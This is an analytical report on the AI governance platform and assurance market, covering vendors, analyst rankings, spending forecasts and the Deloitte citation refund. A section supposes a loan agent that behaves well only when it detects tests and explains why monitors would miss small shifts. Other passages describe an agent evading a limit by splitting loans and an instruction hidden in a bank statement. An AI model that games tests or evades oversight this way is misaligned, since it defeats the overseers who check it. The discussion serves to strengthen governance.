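Approval comes at several points. In IBM's workflow, the use case goes through data gathering, a risk assessment, initial approval and a review by the departments concerned. The finished agent then needs its own validation and approval. IBM advises reviewers to reject a system that misses its performance thresholds. If a system falls below them after launch, IBM suggests changing the thresholds where regulation or expectations have changed, and retiring the system if it still falls short. The platform applies whatever thresholds its customer, the lender, has set.

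An approval in the platform may not control what runs on the lender's servers. In April 2026, Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* described "approval gates" as available, but the connections that would enforce them in developers' release tools were still listed as planned. Without such a connection, a developer with the right access can launch the agent while the platform still shows its status as "draft".

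### After the launch

The platform stores the answers, test results and approvals, and staff can export them as a PDF for an auditor or regulator. *Part A*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's guide to choosing these tools, says a reader should be able to use such records to trace a deployment from the person who approved the use, through the exact model and settings deployed, to what the system did while running. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies often cannot connect their policies to technical logs, which leaves compliance largely "document-driven rather than evidence-based".

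Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Algen.AI, and it presents a product, Traccia, meant to solve the problem. Traccia records each step an agent takes and stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a code that no longer matches if anyone edits the record later. The fingerprint helps detect tampering, but it doesn't indicate whether the record was accurate to begin with. If the loan agent rejects an applicant because of her postcode but writes that her income was too low, the fingerprint will still match the false record.

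Monitoring needs a steady supply of data from the live system. According to IBM's *Managing payload data*, the platform automatically logs inputs and outputs for models on IBM's own service, but customers who use another provider have to send the data themselves, so the lender's engineers must write code that forwards every application and decision. The platform then looks for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs or the model's confidence. If the agent approved half of all applicants in the spring and only 40 per cent in the autumn, the lender would get an alert. The cause could be a recession, an advertising campaign that attracted poorer applicants, or an update to the language model, and the lender's staff would have to find out which.

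This kind of monitoring happens after the event, whereas runtime control checks or blocks inputs, outputs or actions while the system is running. The guardrails in IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* score each message before the user sees it. A message fails if it scores above a limit for something unwanted, such as hate speech or personal information, or below a limit for relevance or consistency with the source documents. The customer chooses the limits. These guardrails could stop the loan agent from sending one applicant another's address, but they would let through a polite, relevant letter that rejects someone who should have got the loan.

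Credo AI's *Agent Governor* checks actions instead of messages. It runs inside the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, and applies the customer's rules each time the agent tries to use a tool. It can allow the action, block it, refer it to a person or give the agent further guidance. In July 2026 the product was a research preview that worked only with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the lender could not yet have used it for loans. Credo AI writes that an agent cannot reason its way around a rule in the harness. That is true of the rule as written, but if the rule sends every loan above €10,000 to a loan officer, an agent could still grant the same applicant two loans of €6,000.

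### Ten products and their prices

Credo AI and IBM are fairly typical of the market. Yang and colleagues compared ten products in the *PASTA* paper and found four common components. All ten products have a registry, nine list risk assessment, eight list automated testing of models, and seven list assessment against particular laws or standards.

| Product | Model testing listed | Compliance assessment listed | Listed price |
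|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyWise | Yes | Questionnaire | $799 a month |
| OneTrust | Yes | Scanning | $827 to $2,275 a month |
| Vanta | No | Scanning | From $14,000 a year |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Yes | None | $36,000 a year |
| Atlan | Yes | None | From $100,000 a year |
| Collibra | Yes | Questionnaire | $170,000 a year |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | None | $29,462 a month |
| Credo AI | No | Questionnaire | Not public |
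| LumeNova | Yes | Questionnaire | Not public |
| OpenLayer | Yes | Scanning | Not public |

Yang and colleagues counted only features for which they found explicit support from the vendor, so the table probably understates what some products do. For example, IBM's documentation describes a questionnaire for the EU AI Act, and Credo AI advertises automated red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Amazon's price would come to more than $350,000 a year, but it is for running one unit of an AI model around the clock, so it isn't comparable with a governance software subscription. Subscription prices range from about $800 a month to $170,000 a year.

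The company that uses the AI system pays for the platform, and some vendors charge by the number of systems. IBM's $36,000 price covers five use cases and 25 users, and VerifyWise's $799 a month covers five use cases and two sets of rules. This pricing gives customers an incentive to leave systems unregistered, although a registry is most useful when it is complete. For example, a lender with five registered systems might have to pay more to register a sixth.

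Questionnaires and scanning have opposite weaknesses. Staff can complete a questionnaire before anyone writes code, when changes are still easy, but the result depends on the accuracy of their answers. They also need a separate form for each law. Scanning tools examine source code or technical data about a running system, so they can reveal errors in those answers. A scan might find that the loan agent sends applicants' names to the outside developer when staff answered that it removes them, but the lender would learn this only after building the agent.

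Yang and colleagues built PASTA as a cheaper kind of questionnaire. The user describes the system once, and a language model compares the description with several laws. Twelve practitioners took 28 minutes on average to write the description, and checking it against five policies took less than two minutes and cost about $3. Its violation scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with experts' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If these results hold, vendors may find it hard to charge much for questionnaires alone. But PASTA assesses only the description, so a mistake there carries over into the result.

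### Who tests the testers

Companies buy these products partly to check whether their AI systems work, but the products themselves also need checking. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, examined AI governance tools published by governments and international bodies, from questionnaires to software. More than 38 per cent mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that earlier research had found problematic for assessing AI systems. The review covered 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so the figure amounts to about seven.

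The problems concerned methods for measuring fairness and for explaining a model's outputs. A method that is sound in the setting it was designed for can be misleading in another, and a tool that produces a score can hide the difference. Kaye and Dixon also found at least 12 items with such methods in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, and noted that many tools lacked features customers would expect of an ordinary product, such as full documentation or required testing. Companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the methods, and also built many of the AI systems the methods were applied to.

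The review is now mainly of historical interest. It ended in October 2023, before watsonx.governance went on sale, and did not cover commercial platforms. The World Privacy Forum's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use* describes Kaye's later study of how governance tools work in practice in Canada, Chile and Singapore.

The newer comparisons of commercial products rely on what vendors publish. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's review from November, assessed 23 products from public documents and tried to separate working controls from previews and promises. It mainly distinguishes between how many of a company's AI systems a product covers and how many it can stop. One product may list every agent in a company but control only a few, while another may reliably block an action without recording the business rule behind it. Neither Frontier's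 review nor the comparison by Yang and colleagues measured how often a platform catches a faulty AI system, which would be difficult because vendors usually keep the workings of their products confidential. Buyers can therefore compare features and prices much more easily than results.

### Registries, identities and guardian agents

Most of the platforms' methods date from when AI systems produced scores or text and a person decided what to do with them. In 2025 and 2026 vendors adapted these methods for agents, in some cases by extending the old registry. IBM, for example, now offers a catalogue where developers register agents and the tools those agents can use, and compare their test results.

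Agent identity is a more substantial addition. An agent needs an account or a digital key for every system it uses, and the company has to decide what each one permits. In an article for The Hacker News (2026), the security vendor Orchid Security warns that companies often give agents keys that never expire and more access than the task requires. Orchid argues that agents look for the shortest way to finish a task and may use a forgotten account to do so. It recommends that each agent have a responsible human sponsor and only temporary, narrow permissions. The loan agent, for instance, would have access to one applicant's file only while processing that application.

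Orchid sells identity software, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is sound. Narrow permissions limit the damage whether the agent has misread an instruction, been tricked by a fraudster or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. The limit works even if the lender doesn't know which of these happened or hasn't detected that anything is wrong.

The most ambitious idea is the "guardian agent", an AI system that supervises other AI systems. Gartner (2025) describes three uses: reviewers check what an AI system has written, monitors track what it does so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors change or block its actions as it works. A protector might stop the loan agent from paying money into an account that isn't the applicant's. Gartner argues that supervision should be automated because people cannot keep up with many agents exchanging messages at machine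 speed. It forecast that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15 per cent of the market for AI agents by 2030.

In February 2026 Gartner published its first guide to this market. According to The Hacker News, products must cover three areas to qualify: a visible record of what agents do, continuing checks that the agents remain secure and compliant, and enforcement while they run. The products take several technical forms, each with different gaps in coverage. A gateway checks the traffic between agents and their tools, but has no effect on an agent that takes another route. A module built into one company's agent platform can act quickly, but does not cover agents elsewhere. Standalone products that collect logs are the easiest to install, but many of them observe more than they intervene. Gartner wants companies to have an independent layer of guardians that works across all their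 providers, though it found that most existing deployments were prototypes or pilots.

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents, and so need such a thing, vary widely. Gartner polled 147 technology executives in May 2025, and 28 per cent had deployed agents. A 2025 survey by the investment firm Team8, which Orchid cites, found that nearly 70 per cent of enterprises had agents in production. The surveys reached different people, and part of the gap may also come from Orchid's broad description of an agent as any system that can answer and act.

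Guardian agents can also fail. Gartner's guide, as quoted in DTEX's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), tells companies to "Guard the Guardians themselves". If the lender's guardian uses the same language model as the loan agent, a misleading document that fools the loan agent may well fool the guardian too.

Vendors are also using AI for the paperwork. Credo AI's assistant, GAIA, can retrieve evidence, assess risks and draft governance plans. IBM plans to offer agents that help register new AI systems, according to *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026). These tools could save a lot of tedious work, but they could also produce a fluent risk assessment that no one at the lender has thought about, based on documents that no one has checked.

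### If the model behaves differently when tested

The bank guidance of 2011 assumed that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is examining it. IBM's guide to monitoring warns that a system can pass every test and still fail in use, but it attributes this to changes in users' behaviour, changes in the data and hostile inputs, all of which come from outside the model. Suppose instead that the language model behind the loan agent responds to signs of a test, such as invented names and suspiciously round incomes in the lender's test applications. The agent could then follow the lending policy carefully on test applications but not on real ones.

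A platform could detect some versions of this. If the agent always fetched the credit report in testing but skips it for a third of real applicants, a log of its steps would show the difference, and a rule in the harness could block any decision made without the report. If it approved half the test applicants but approves 60 per cent of the real ones, the drift monitor should raise an alert. Eventually, an unusual number of defaults in the lender's repayment records would also suggest a problem.

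Smaller differences would be much harder to find. With 1,000 applications a month and an approval rate of about 50 per cent, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If the agent wrongly approved ten extra loans a month, the rate would rise by only one point. If it wrongly approved 50 people and wrongly rejected 50 others, the rate would not change at all. The letters to applicants could still pass every guardrail, and each decision could come with a plausible reason.

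Even a clear alert would not show why the model's behaviour had changed, because the platform receives only the model's inputs and outputs. The computation that connects them takes place on the developer's computers. The lender's staff would see that the model treated real applicants differently from test applicants. They would probably first suspect unrepresentative test data, a common problem, and might adjust the thresholds.

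A better method would be to mix invented applications in with real ones. The lender would work out the right decision for each invented application beforehand, and the platform could store these answers and compare them with the agent's decisions. The invented applications would need realistic names, bank statements and credit files. If the model could still distinguish them from real ones, the lender would get a falsely reassuring result.

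## How analyst firms turned AI governance into a software category

Buyers have little evidence about how well AI governance platforms work, so they rely heavily on the opinions of analyst firms. Gartner, Forrester and IDC study business technology and sell reports and advice about it. When one of these firms names a kind of software, defines it and ranks its vendors, purchasing departments have a category to buy from. All three had done this for AI governance by June 2026.

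### Why a ranking affects purchases

Suppose the lender with the loan agent decides to buy a platform. Gartner has counted more than 100 vendors that market AI governance capabilities, according to Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*, and the lender's compliance manager has no time to try them all. A ranking narrows the choice to a dozen or so. It also helps the manager get a budget, because the finance director will more readily fund a recognised type of software than an unfamiliar one. If the purchase goes badly, the manager can cite the ranking to defend the decision.

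Vendors use the rankings in the same way. Holistic AI, which also audits hiring tools in New York, recommends Gartner's reports to anyone who is "building the internal case" for a platform, and invites readers who already have a shortlist to get in touch. Vendors can also buy the right to distribute a report in which they did well. IBM's web page *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers Gartner's report to readers who register, and Truyo, a much smaller vendor, offers a "complimentary" copy. The lender's manager gets the report without paying for a Gartner subscription, and the vendor gets the name of someone who may soon spend $36,000 a year or more on a platform.

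Some of these copies are partial. *IDC MarketScape* (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025) assessed 20 vendors, but the excerpt that Microsoft distributes profiles only Microsoft and states on its first page that Microsoft is a Leader. It does include IDC's warning that customers could become locked in to Microsoft's products.

Analysts earn money from both buyers and vendors. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a press release, describes the firm as a partner to "C-Level executives and technology providers". Gartner sells buyers product comparisons and reviews of vendors' proposals, and sells vendors data on their competitors' market share. It maintains that no third party influences its research. It also publishes that research as opinion, and the disclaimer under Ashoori and Byrd's announcement of IBM's placing states that readers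 should not treat it as fact.

Vendors can influence a category even if nobody pays for a good placing, because analysts learn about products largely from the companies that make them. Gartner advertises more than 23,000 vendor briefings, and IDC's analysts score vendors partly from surveys and interviews with those vendors. Monitaur, another vendor, boasts of "a seat at the table shaping this category" in its announcement *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader*. Analysts who work this way will probably define a category by what is already on sale, and they have little reason to turn a problem into a criterion if no vendor offers a remedy for it.

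### Three firms, three sets of leaders

IDC published its first assessment of AI governance platforms in November 2023. Forrester followed in April 2025 with an overview of 22 vendors (ModelOp, 2025) and ranked ten in its "Wave" later that year. According to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave*, a vendor had to come up often in Forrester's conversations with its clients, and other vendors had to recognise it as a competitor. The first requirement is somewhat circular, since those clients partly learn from Forrester which vendors exist. IDC's second assessment, in December 2025, had more concrete rules, requiring at least 25 customers and a year on the market.

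Gartner issued a market guide, which describes a market without ranking vendors, on 4 November 2025, according to Monitaur. Its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms followed on 16 June 2026. A Magic Quadrant plots each vendor's "ability to execute" on the vertical axis and "completeness of vision" on the horizontal axis. Leaders score well on both, Challengers mainly on execution, Visionaries mainly on vision, and Niche Players on neither.

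| Date | Evaluation | Vendors | Leaders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Forrester Wave | 10 | Credo AI, IBM |
| December 2025 | IDC MarketScape | 20 | Dataiku, IBM, Microsoft |
| June 2026 | Gartner Magic Quadrant | 13 | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |

IBM did well with all the firms, but they disagreed sharply about Credo AI. According to a Credo AI press release, Forrester gave the company the highest possible score on 12 of 19 criteria, including adoption, and Forrester's analyst wrote that it had the highest adoption among large global enterprises. Gartner named Credo AI a Visionary. By the account of OneTrust, also a Visionary, Gartner's chart places Credo AI below OneTrust, ModelOp and Airia, which means Gartner rated its ability to execute lower than theirs.

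Large software companies improved their products in the year between the two evaluations, which may explain some of the difference. The analysts' preferences probably played a part too. Forrester considered a company's origins in governance the best predictor of a complete product, which favours specialists such as Credo AI.

Gartner also scored each vendor's product separately from the vendor's position on its chart. Holistic AI got the highest mark for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5, although the chart shows it as a Challenger. By shortlisting only the three Leaders, the lender's manager would miss that product, as well as Microsoft and Dataiku, which are not among Gartner's 13. Berman (2026) celebrates Dataiku as an IDC Leader in *Dataiku named a Leader for Unified AI Governance in IDC Marketscape 2025-2026*. Microsoft and Dataiku may have failed one of Gartner's entry rules, so their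 absence does not mean Gartner judged them worse.

Customer reviews could settle some of these disagreements, but few customers have written them. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* lists 54 products. The first 20 had 53 ratings in total, including two for IBM's product and one for ServiceNow's.

### What the criteria measure

Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) defines the platforms as tools to "centrally define, approve and enforce responsible AI policies" for a company's AI uses, applications and agents. It scores products on 13 capabilities. Discovery and registry, usage reporting, and data usage mapping help a company know what AI it has. Compliance risk management, policy management and enforcement, and dynamic risk scoring deal with rules and risks. Evidence collection, workflow and approvals, and the audit trail produce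 records. The other four are interoperability, a business-friendly user experience, ease of implementation, and "AI value tracking", which helps a company see what it gets for its money.

None of the 13 mentions severe risks. Neither do Forrester's 19 criteria, which Collibra lists in full and which include observability, data governance and pricing flexibility. Gartner's feature list of November 2025 gives examples of the risks a platform should handle, such as bias, data leakage, privacy, security and robustness. Gartner comes closest to mass casualties in its forecast that "death by AI" legal claims will double by 2029 where guardrails are missing. *Credo AI Recognized in the Gartner Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms* (Jana, 2025) repeats this forecast to potential customers. The forecast is about the liability of companies whose systems kill people, a much smaller matter than the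 catastrophes in Dafoe's research agenda.

This omission is sensible for most buyers. The lender's loan agent cannot cause a mass-casualty event, so a criterion about one would not help the lender choose between IBM and OneTrust. Some of the listed capabilities could also reduce severe risks if the customer wrote suitable rules. For example, software that can stop an agent from paying out a loan might also stop one from copying itself to another server. But Gartner scores how well the platform enforces the customer's policy and does not judge what the policy leaves out.

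Gartner's 13 capabilities don't include the share of faulty AI systems that a platform catches, and this gap should bother ordinary buyers more. Both the lender and an alignment researcher would want to know that figure.

### Conflicting estimates of the market

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million that year and pass $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million, 44 per cent less, without mentioning the earlier figure. Other forecasts add to the confusion, and some are public only because vendors quote them.

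| Forecast | What it covers | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | $15.8 billion in 2030 |
| Gartner, November 2025, as told by Jana | "AI governance market" | $309 million in 2025, nearly $4.8 billion by 2034 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | "Spending on AI governance" | $492 million in 2026, over $1 billion by 2030 |
| Gartner, June 2026, as quoted by Monitaur | AI governance platforms | $65 million in 2024, $1,434 million by 2030 |
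| Gartner, August 2026 | AI governance platforms, as part of "securing AI" | $275 million in 2026, $462 million in 2027 |

(Monitaur's page has "$1,434 billion", but the growth rate it quotes, 67.5 per cent a year, gives millions.)

Gartner seems more likely to have changed what it was counting between February and August than to have lowered its estimate. The February release is unclear about what its figures cover. Its headline refers to platforms, but one sentence applies the $1 billion to "total compliance spend", which could include much more than platforms. *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026), a news article about the release, describes the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance". In August, Gartner counted governance platforms separately from two related products, AI usage control ($433 million) and gateways ($251 million). Some of the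 spending it counted as governance in February could have been moved to either of these categories.

The growth rates also suggest that the two forecasts measure the market differently. Growth from $492 million to just over $1 billion in four years is about 19 per cent a year, but the August forecast is for 68 per cent growth in 2027 alone.

For platforms, the August figure is better because it belongs to a defined segment and is more consistent with the forecast in the Magic Quadrant. From $65 million in 2024, the market would have had to grow by 175 per cent a year to reach $492 million in 2026, compared with 106 per cent a year to reach $275 million. The lower rate is still fast but easier to believe. Holistic AI nevertheless used the $492 million figure to advertise its place in the Magic Quadrant.

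By either estimate, the market for AI governance platforms is tiny next to the market for the AI they are meant to govern. Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026. For every $1,000 of that, they will spend about $4 on governance platforms by the August estimate, or $8 by the February one. The comparison leaves out what companies pay their own compliance staff and outside advisers, so it understates their total spending on governance.

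Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts about 11 times as much spending in 2030 as Gartner's Magic Quadrant does. It probably counts more kinds of software, since it expects tools for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge into one product. The analysts also complain that the label has become too broad. In a later post, Forrester describes many different offerings as "all labeled as 'AI governance'", and its 2026 overview uses the term "responsible AI solutions" instead. That overview covers 30 vendors, according to RecordPoint's *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer*. Frontier finds that the label covers at least four jobs: running a company's AI programme, checking particular models, authorising decisions in live systems, and detecting attacks.

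In its February release, Gartner called AI governance platforms a "critical necessity". But in its July report on the vendors, as Airia (2026) summarises it, Gartner estimated that 5 per cent of enterprises require one, rising to 25 per cent by the end of 2028.

### Does a platform make governance 3.4 times likelier to work?

Gartner's February release also includes a statistic that is useful to vendors in sales presentations. The firm surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to govern their AI highly effectively than those without one.

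Gartner's result may arise because organisations with good governance are more likely to buy platforms. A company needs staff who care about governance before anyone asks for the software, and those staff would improve its governance anyway. The following invented figures show how this could happen. Of 360 organisations, 120 have a well-staffed governance team and 240 do not. AI governance is effective in 60 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, and a platform makes no difference in either.

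| Organisations that govern effectively | With a platform | Without a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Poorly staffed | 3 of 30 | 21 of 210 |
| All | 63 of 130 (48 per cent) | 33 of 230 (14 per cent) |

In this example, organisations that own a platform are 3.4 times more likely to be effective, even though the software makes no difference. This is because most well-staffed organisations bought a platform and most others did not.

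Gartner does not explain in the release how it measured effectiveness. Surveys of this kind usually ask respondents to rate their own organisation, and a manager who pushed to buy a platform has a reason to report that governance is going well. And if "effective" partly means having a complete inventory and records ready for an auditor, companies that bought software to produce them will score higher even if their AI systems cause no less harm.

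Platforms may still be useful. A lender that was unaware of half its AI systems would surely govern them better after finding them. To learn how much of the difference comes from the software, Gartner would have to track the same organisations before and after they bought a platform, and count something outside the buyer's control, such as errors found by an independent auditor.

### Regulation and the European delay

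Gartner attributes demand mainly to law. It forecast in February that AI regulation would quadruple by 2030 and cover 75 per cent of the world's economies, and that effective governance technology could cut compliance costs by 20 per cent. Trustible, a vendor that Gartner mentioned but did not rank, also says that regulatory pressure is speeding up purchases. Credo AI's press release about the Forrester Wave quotes a customer, the chief data scientist of AdeptID, who says the platform made his company's preparations for the EU AI Act at least ten times faster than manual work. Vendors choose their own testimonials, but this one does show that the customer was paying for help with compliance.

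Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which gives the lender another 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, sets out the new dates.

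Few vendors publish what they earn from these platforms, so there is little evidence of how the delay affected sales. The timing makes it hard to attribute Gartner's lower August figure to the delay. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, three months before Gartner published the higher figure, and the Magic Quadrant forecast that matches the lower one came out in June, before the amendment took effect. Some companies that would have bought a platform in the spring of 2026 just to meet the August deadline have presumably put it off, but Gartner still expected the market to grow by 68 per cent in 2027.

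The argument for buying AI governance software may have changed more than its sales have. In August, Gartner attributed growth in the wider market for securing AI to attacks, vulnerabilities and autonomous agents, and hardly mentioned regulation. A fraudster who tricks a lender's AI agent is a problem for the lender regardless of when EU rules take effect.

At least one company was still investing in European compliance in October 2026, when the data company Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich startup, to automate work on the EU AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*). Stan also reports that the EU's enforcement unit for frontier models has 36 people.

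### Security and data companies buy the startups

Collibra's purchase was one of many. In August 2026 Anaconda, best known for its Python tools, bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance functions (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes security vendors' purchases of AI specialists as a theme of much of the year. Frontier's vendor list includes several startups that have been acquired, such as Lakera by Check Point and CalypsoAI by F5, both security deals, and TruEra by the data company Snowflake.

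Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms, because the platforms often build on systems that customers already have for data and compliance. It predicts that security firms will mostly buy startups that protect AI applications or control how staff use AI. A takeover can help customers by rescuing a supplier that might have run out of money, but Gartner warned in February that it can also stifle innovation and leave them with a product that no longer meets their needs. The lender would be particularly affected if a new owner discontinued its platform, which would hold years of approvals and test results.

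The deals also raise the question of whether AI governance is a separate product from AI security. Credo AI, which sells only governance, argues that it is, because security "stops attackers from making your agent do the wrong thing", while governance determines what the agent should do and proves that the company decided it properly. It warns that a platform that tries to do both will do neither completely. Airia, which sells both together, says that "governance without enforcement is simply documentation". Each company recommends what it sells, but Airia's point is hard to dispute for agents that act before anyone reads the record.

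Credo AI's division between security and governance doesn't cover every way the loan agent can fail. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a bank statement, the lender has a security problem, and if the product manager forgot to set a limit on loans, it has a governance problem. But suppose the agent gets round the lender's limit by splitting one large loan into two. The limit was reasonable and no attacker was involved, so the failure belongs to neither discipline. Airia's software could block the second loan, but only if someone at the lender had thought to write a rule against split loans.

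## Consultancies and professional certificates

A company can hire a consultancy to come up with rules such as a ban on split loans. The largest sellers of this advice are the Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit most large companies and also run big consulting businesses. They sell help with AI under names such as "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI", and have more recently begun to sell AI assurance.

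### What the large firms sell

Suppose the lender hires one of these firms before it launches the loan agent. The consultants might start by drafting a policy on what staff may use AI for, who approves a new system and which decisions a person must make. They might then build the inventory by interviewing departments and searching contracts for software with AI in it. A readiness review compares the lender's practices with the requirements of a law or standard, such as the EU AI Act, and lists the missing documents and controls. The consultants do all of this work for the lender, so if they discover that nobody checks the agent's rejections, they tell the manager who hired them, and the lender decides what to do.

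A formal assurance opinion is for someone other than the lender, such as an investor considering buying its loans. The firm tests evidence against stated criteria and signs a conclusion. Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm tests enough to state positively that, say, the lender's controls over the agent worked throughout the year. For limited assurance, it tests less and states only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise. The investor also needs to check the criteria. If they cover only controls, the lender could get a favourable opinion because loan officers reviewed every case the policy required, even if the agent decided many of the other cases badly.

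*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported on 2 June that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services, and that the accounting groups hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social figures. PwC (2025) launched its service the next day and called it the first of its kind. BABL AI and others had already been auditing hiring tools in New York for about two years, so PwC was at most the first large accounting firm to offer such a service. According to Accounting Today's *EY, KPMG upgrade AI capacities for auditors*, EY's framework considers risks in a system's design, data, algorithms and performance, along with bias, resiliency, explainability and transparency, a list that largely resembles the ethics codes of the late 2010s.

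### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Clients rarely publish assurance reports, so outsiders seldom see how the work is done. In one exception, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework and its IT system, which automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the job as an "independent assurance review". Such a system raises much the same questions as a loan agent: whether it follows the law, and whether anyone notices when it doesn't.

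Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread problems with the framework. A welfare academic then noticed many errors in the report and told a journalist, who put them to the department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, sent the allegations to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of the day. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August. Three days later, the Department of Finance (2025) was also discussing the matter with Deloitte.

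The department put a corrected version of Deloitte's report on its website on Friday 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the original contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes from the new version, rewrote the reference list and admitted that it had used AI. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department's secretary on 14 October. It refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 per cent of the contract.

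These errors were easy to catch, since anyone who looked up the references would have found that some did not exist. Deloitte's reviewers and the department that accepted the report both missed them. The firm also had money for the technology, having said it would invest $3 billion in generative AI through its 2030 financial year (Paoli, 2025). The control that failed was a simple one, having a person check AI output before release, and clients pay Deloitte to design controls of this kind.

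The recommendations did not change in the corrected version, so the findings about the penalty system may well have been sound. A single report is also weak evidence of how often a firm of Deloitte's size makes such mistakes. But people buy assurance so they don't have to redo the work, and a reader who finds an invented court quotation has to wonder what else nobody checked. The academic could find the errors only because the government had published the report. If a bank had commissioned a similar review for its own use, the invented references might still be in it.

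### When one firm advises and assures

The large firms also have a conflict of interest that a small auditing company can more easily avoid. If a firm wrote the lender's AI policy and later returned to give an opinion on the lender's controls, it would be judging its own work, and a bad result would embarrass colleagues and endanger future consulting fees. Even an honest partner could be biased, because reviewers tend to find a design reasonable when their own firm produced it.

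Accountants know this problem well. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, and its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act then barred auditors of companies listed in the United States from selling those clients several other services, including the design of financial information systems. That ban protects financial audits, but for other kinds of assurance the profession relies mainly on its international ethics code, which requires independence and treats a firm's review of its own work as a threat to that independence.

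In its launch announcement, PwC offers "independent assurance and other related services". In *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients*, Leigh Bates, the firm's global AI risk leader, describes helping clients to "build credible, trustworthy systems". PwC can advise one company and assure another without reviewing its own work. Even then, the partner who signs an assurance opinion has a reason to please the client, which may buy consulting the next year. Consultancies can also have a stake in the software. Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, has invested in Credo AI and uses its platform.

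Having one firm both advise and audit has some merit. Consultants who have spent six months inside the lender know which databases the agent uses and which manager ignores alerts, whereas an outside auditor may spend weeks just getting access. The lender would probably do better to keep the first firm as its adviser, hire a second firm for the audit opinion, and give the second firm everything the first one learned. This costs more, which is presumably why some clients will choose not to do it.

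### The British count of the industry

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at 524 companies and about 12,500 staff, or roughly 24 people per company. Their gross value added, meaning the value of what they produced minus the cost of what they bought in, was about £1.01 billion in 2024. The government thinks this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if certain barriers fall, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years.

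The £1.01 billion in value added, or roughly $1.3 billion, is more than twice Gartner's February forecast of $492 million for worldwide spending on AI governance in 2026, the higher of the firm's two figures. Value added and spending are different measures, but the gap suggests that more of the money in this field pays for people than for platforms. Some of those people are not independent, since the roadmap counts developers and users of AI among those who can carry out assurance and describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. It also mentions an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining how that relates to the 524.

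According to the roadmap, four things hold the industry back. Buyers can't tell good services from bad. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who know both machine learning and law. Clients often refuse to share training data or model details because they want to protect trade secrets, put commercial delivery first or are unaware of the risks their systems pose. And firms, developers and researchers have few places to work on new methods together.

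As evidence of poor quality, the roadmap cites the World Privacy Forum's finding that 38 per cent of AI governance tools had faulty measures. The government applies this figure to tools "on the market", but the review behind it, by Kaye and Dixon, did not cover commercial products. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the market, though the government may still be right about its quality.

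The government considered three remedies: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, because the other two need technical standards that are still immature, and certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. This reasoning is sensible, but it also applies to certifying individuals. According to the government's roadmap, nobody is yet sure which combination of skills an assurance professional needs, so an examiner would have trouble deciding what to test. The first tasks are therefore modest: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information that auditors need from clients.

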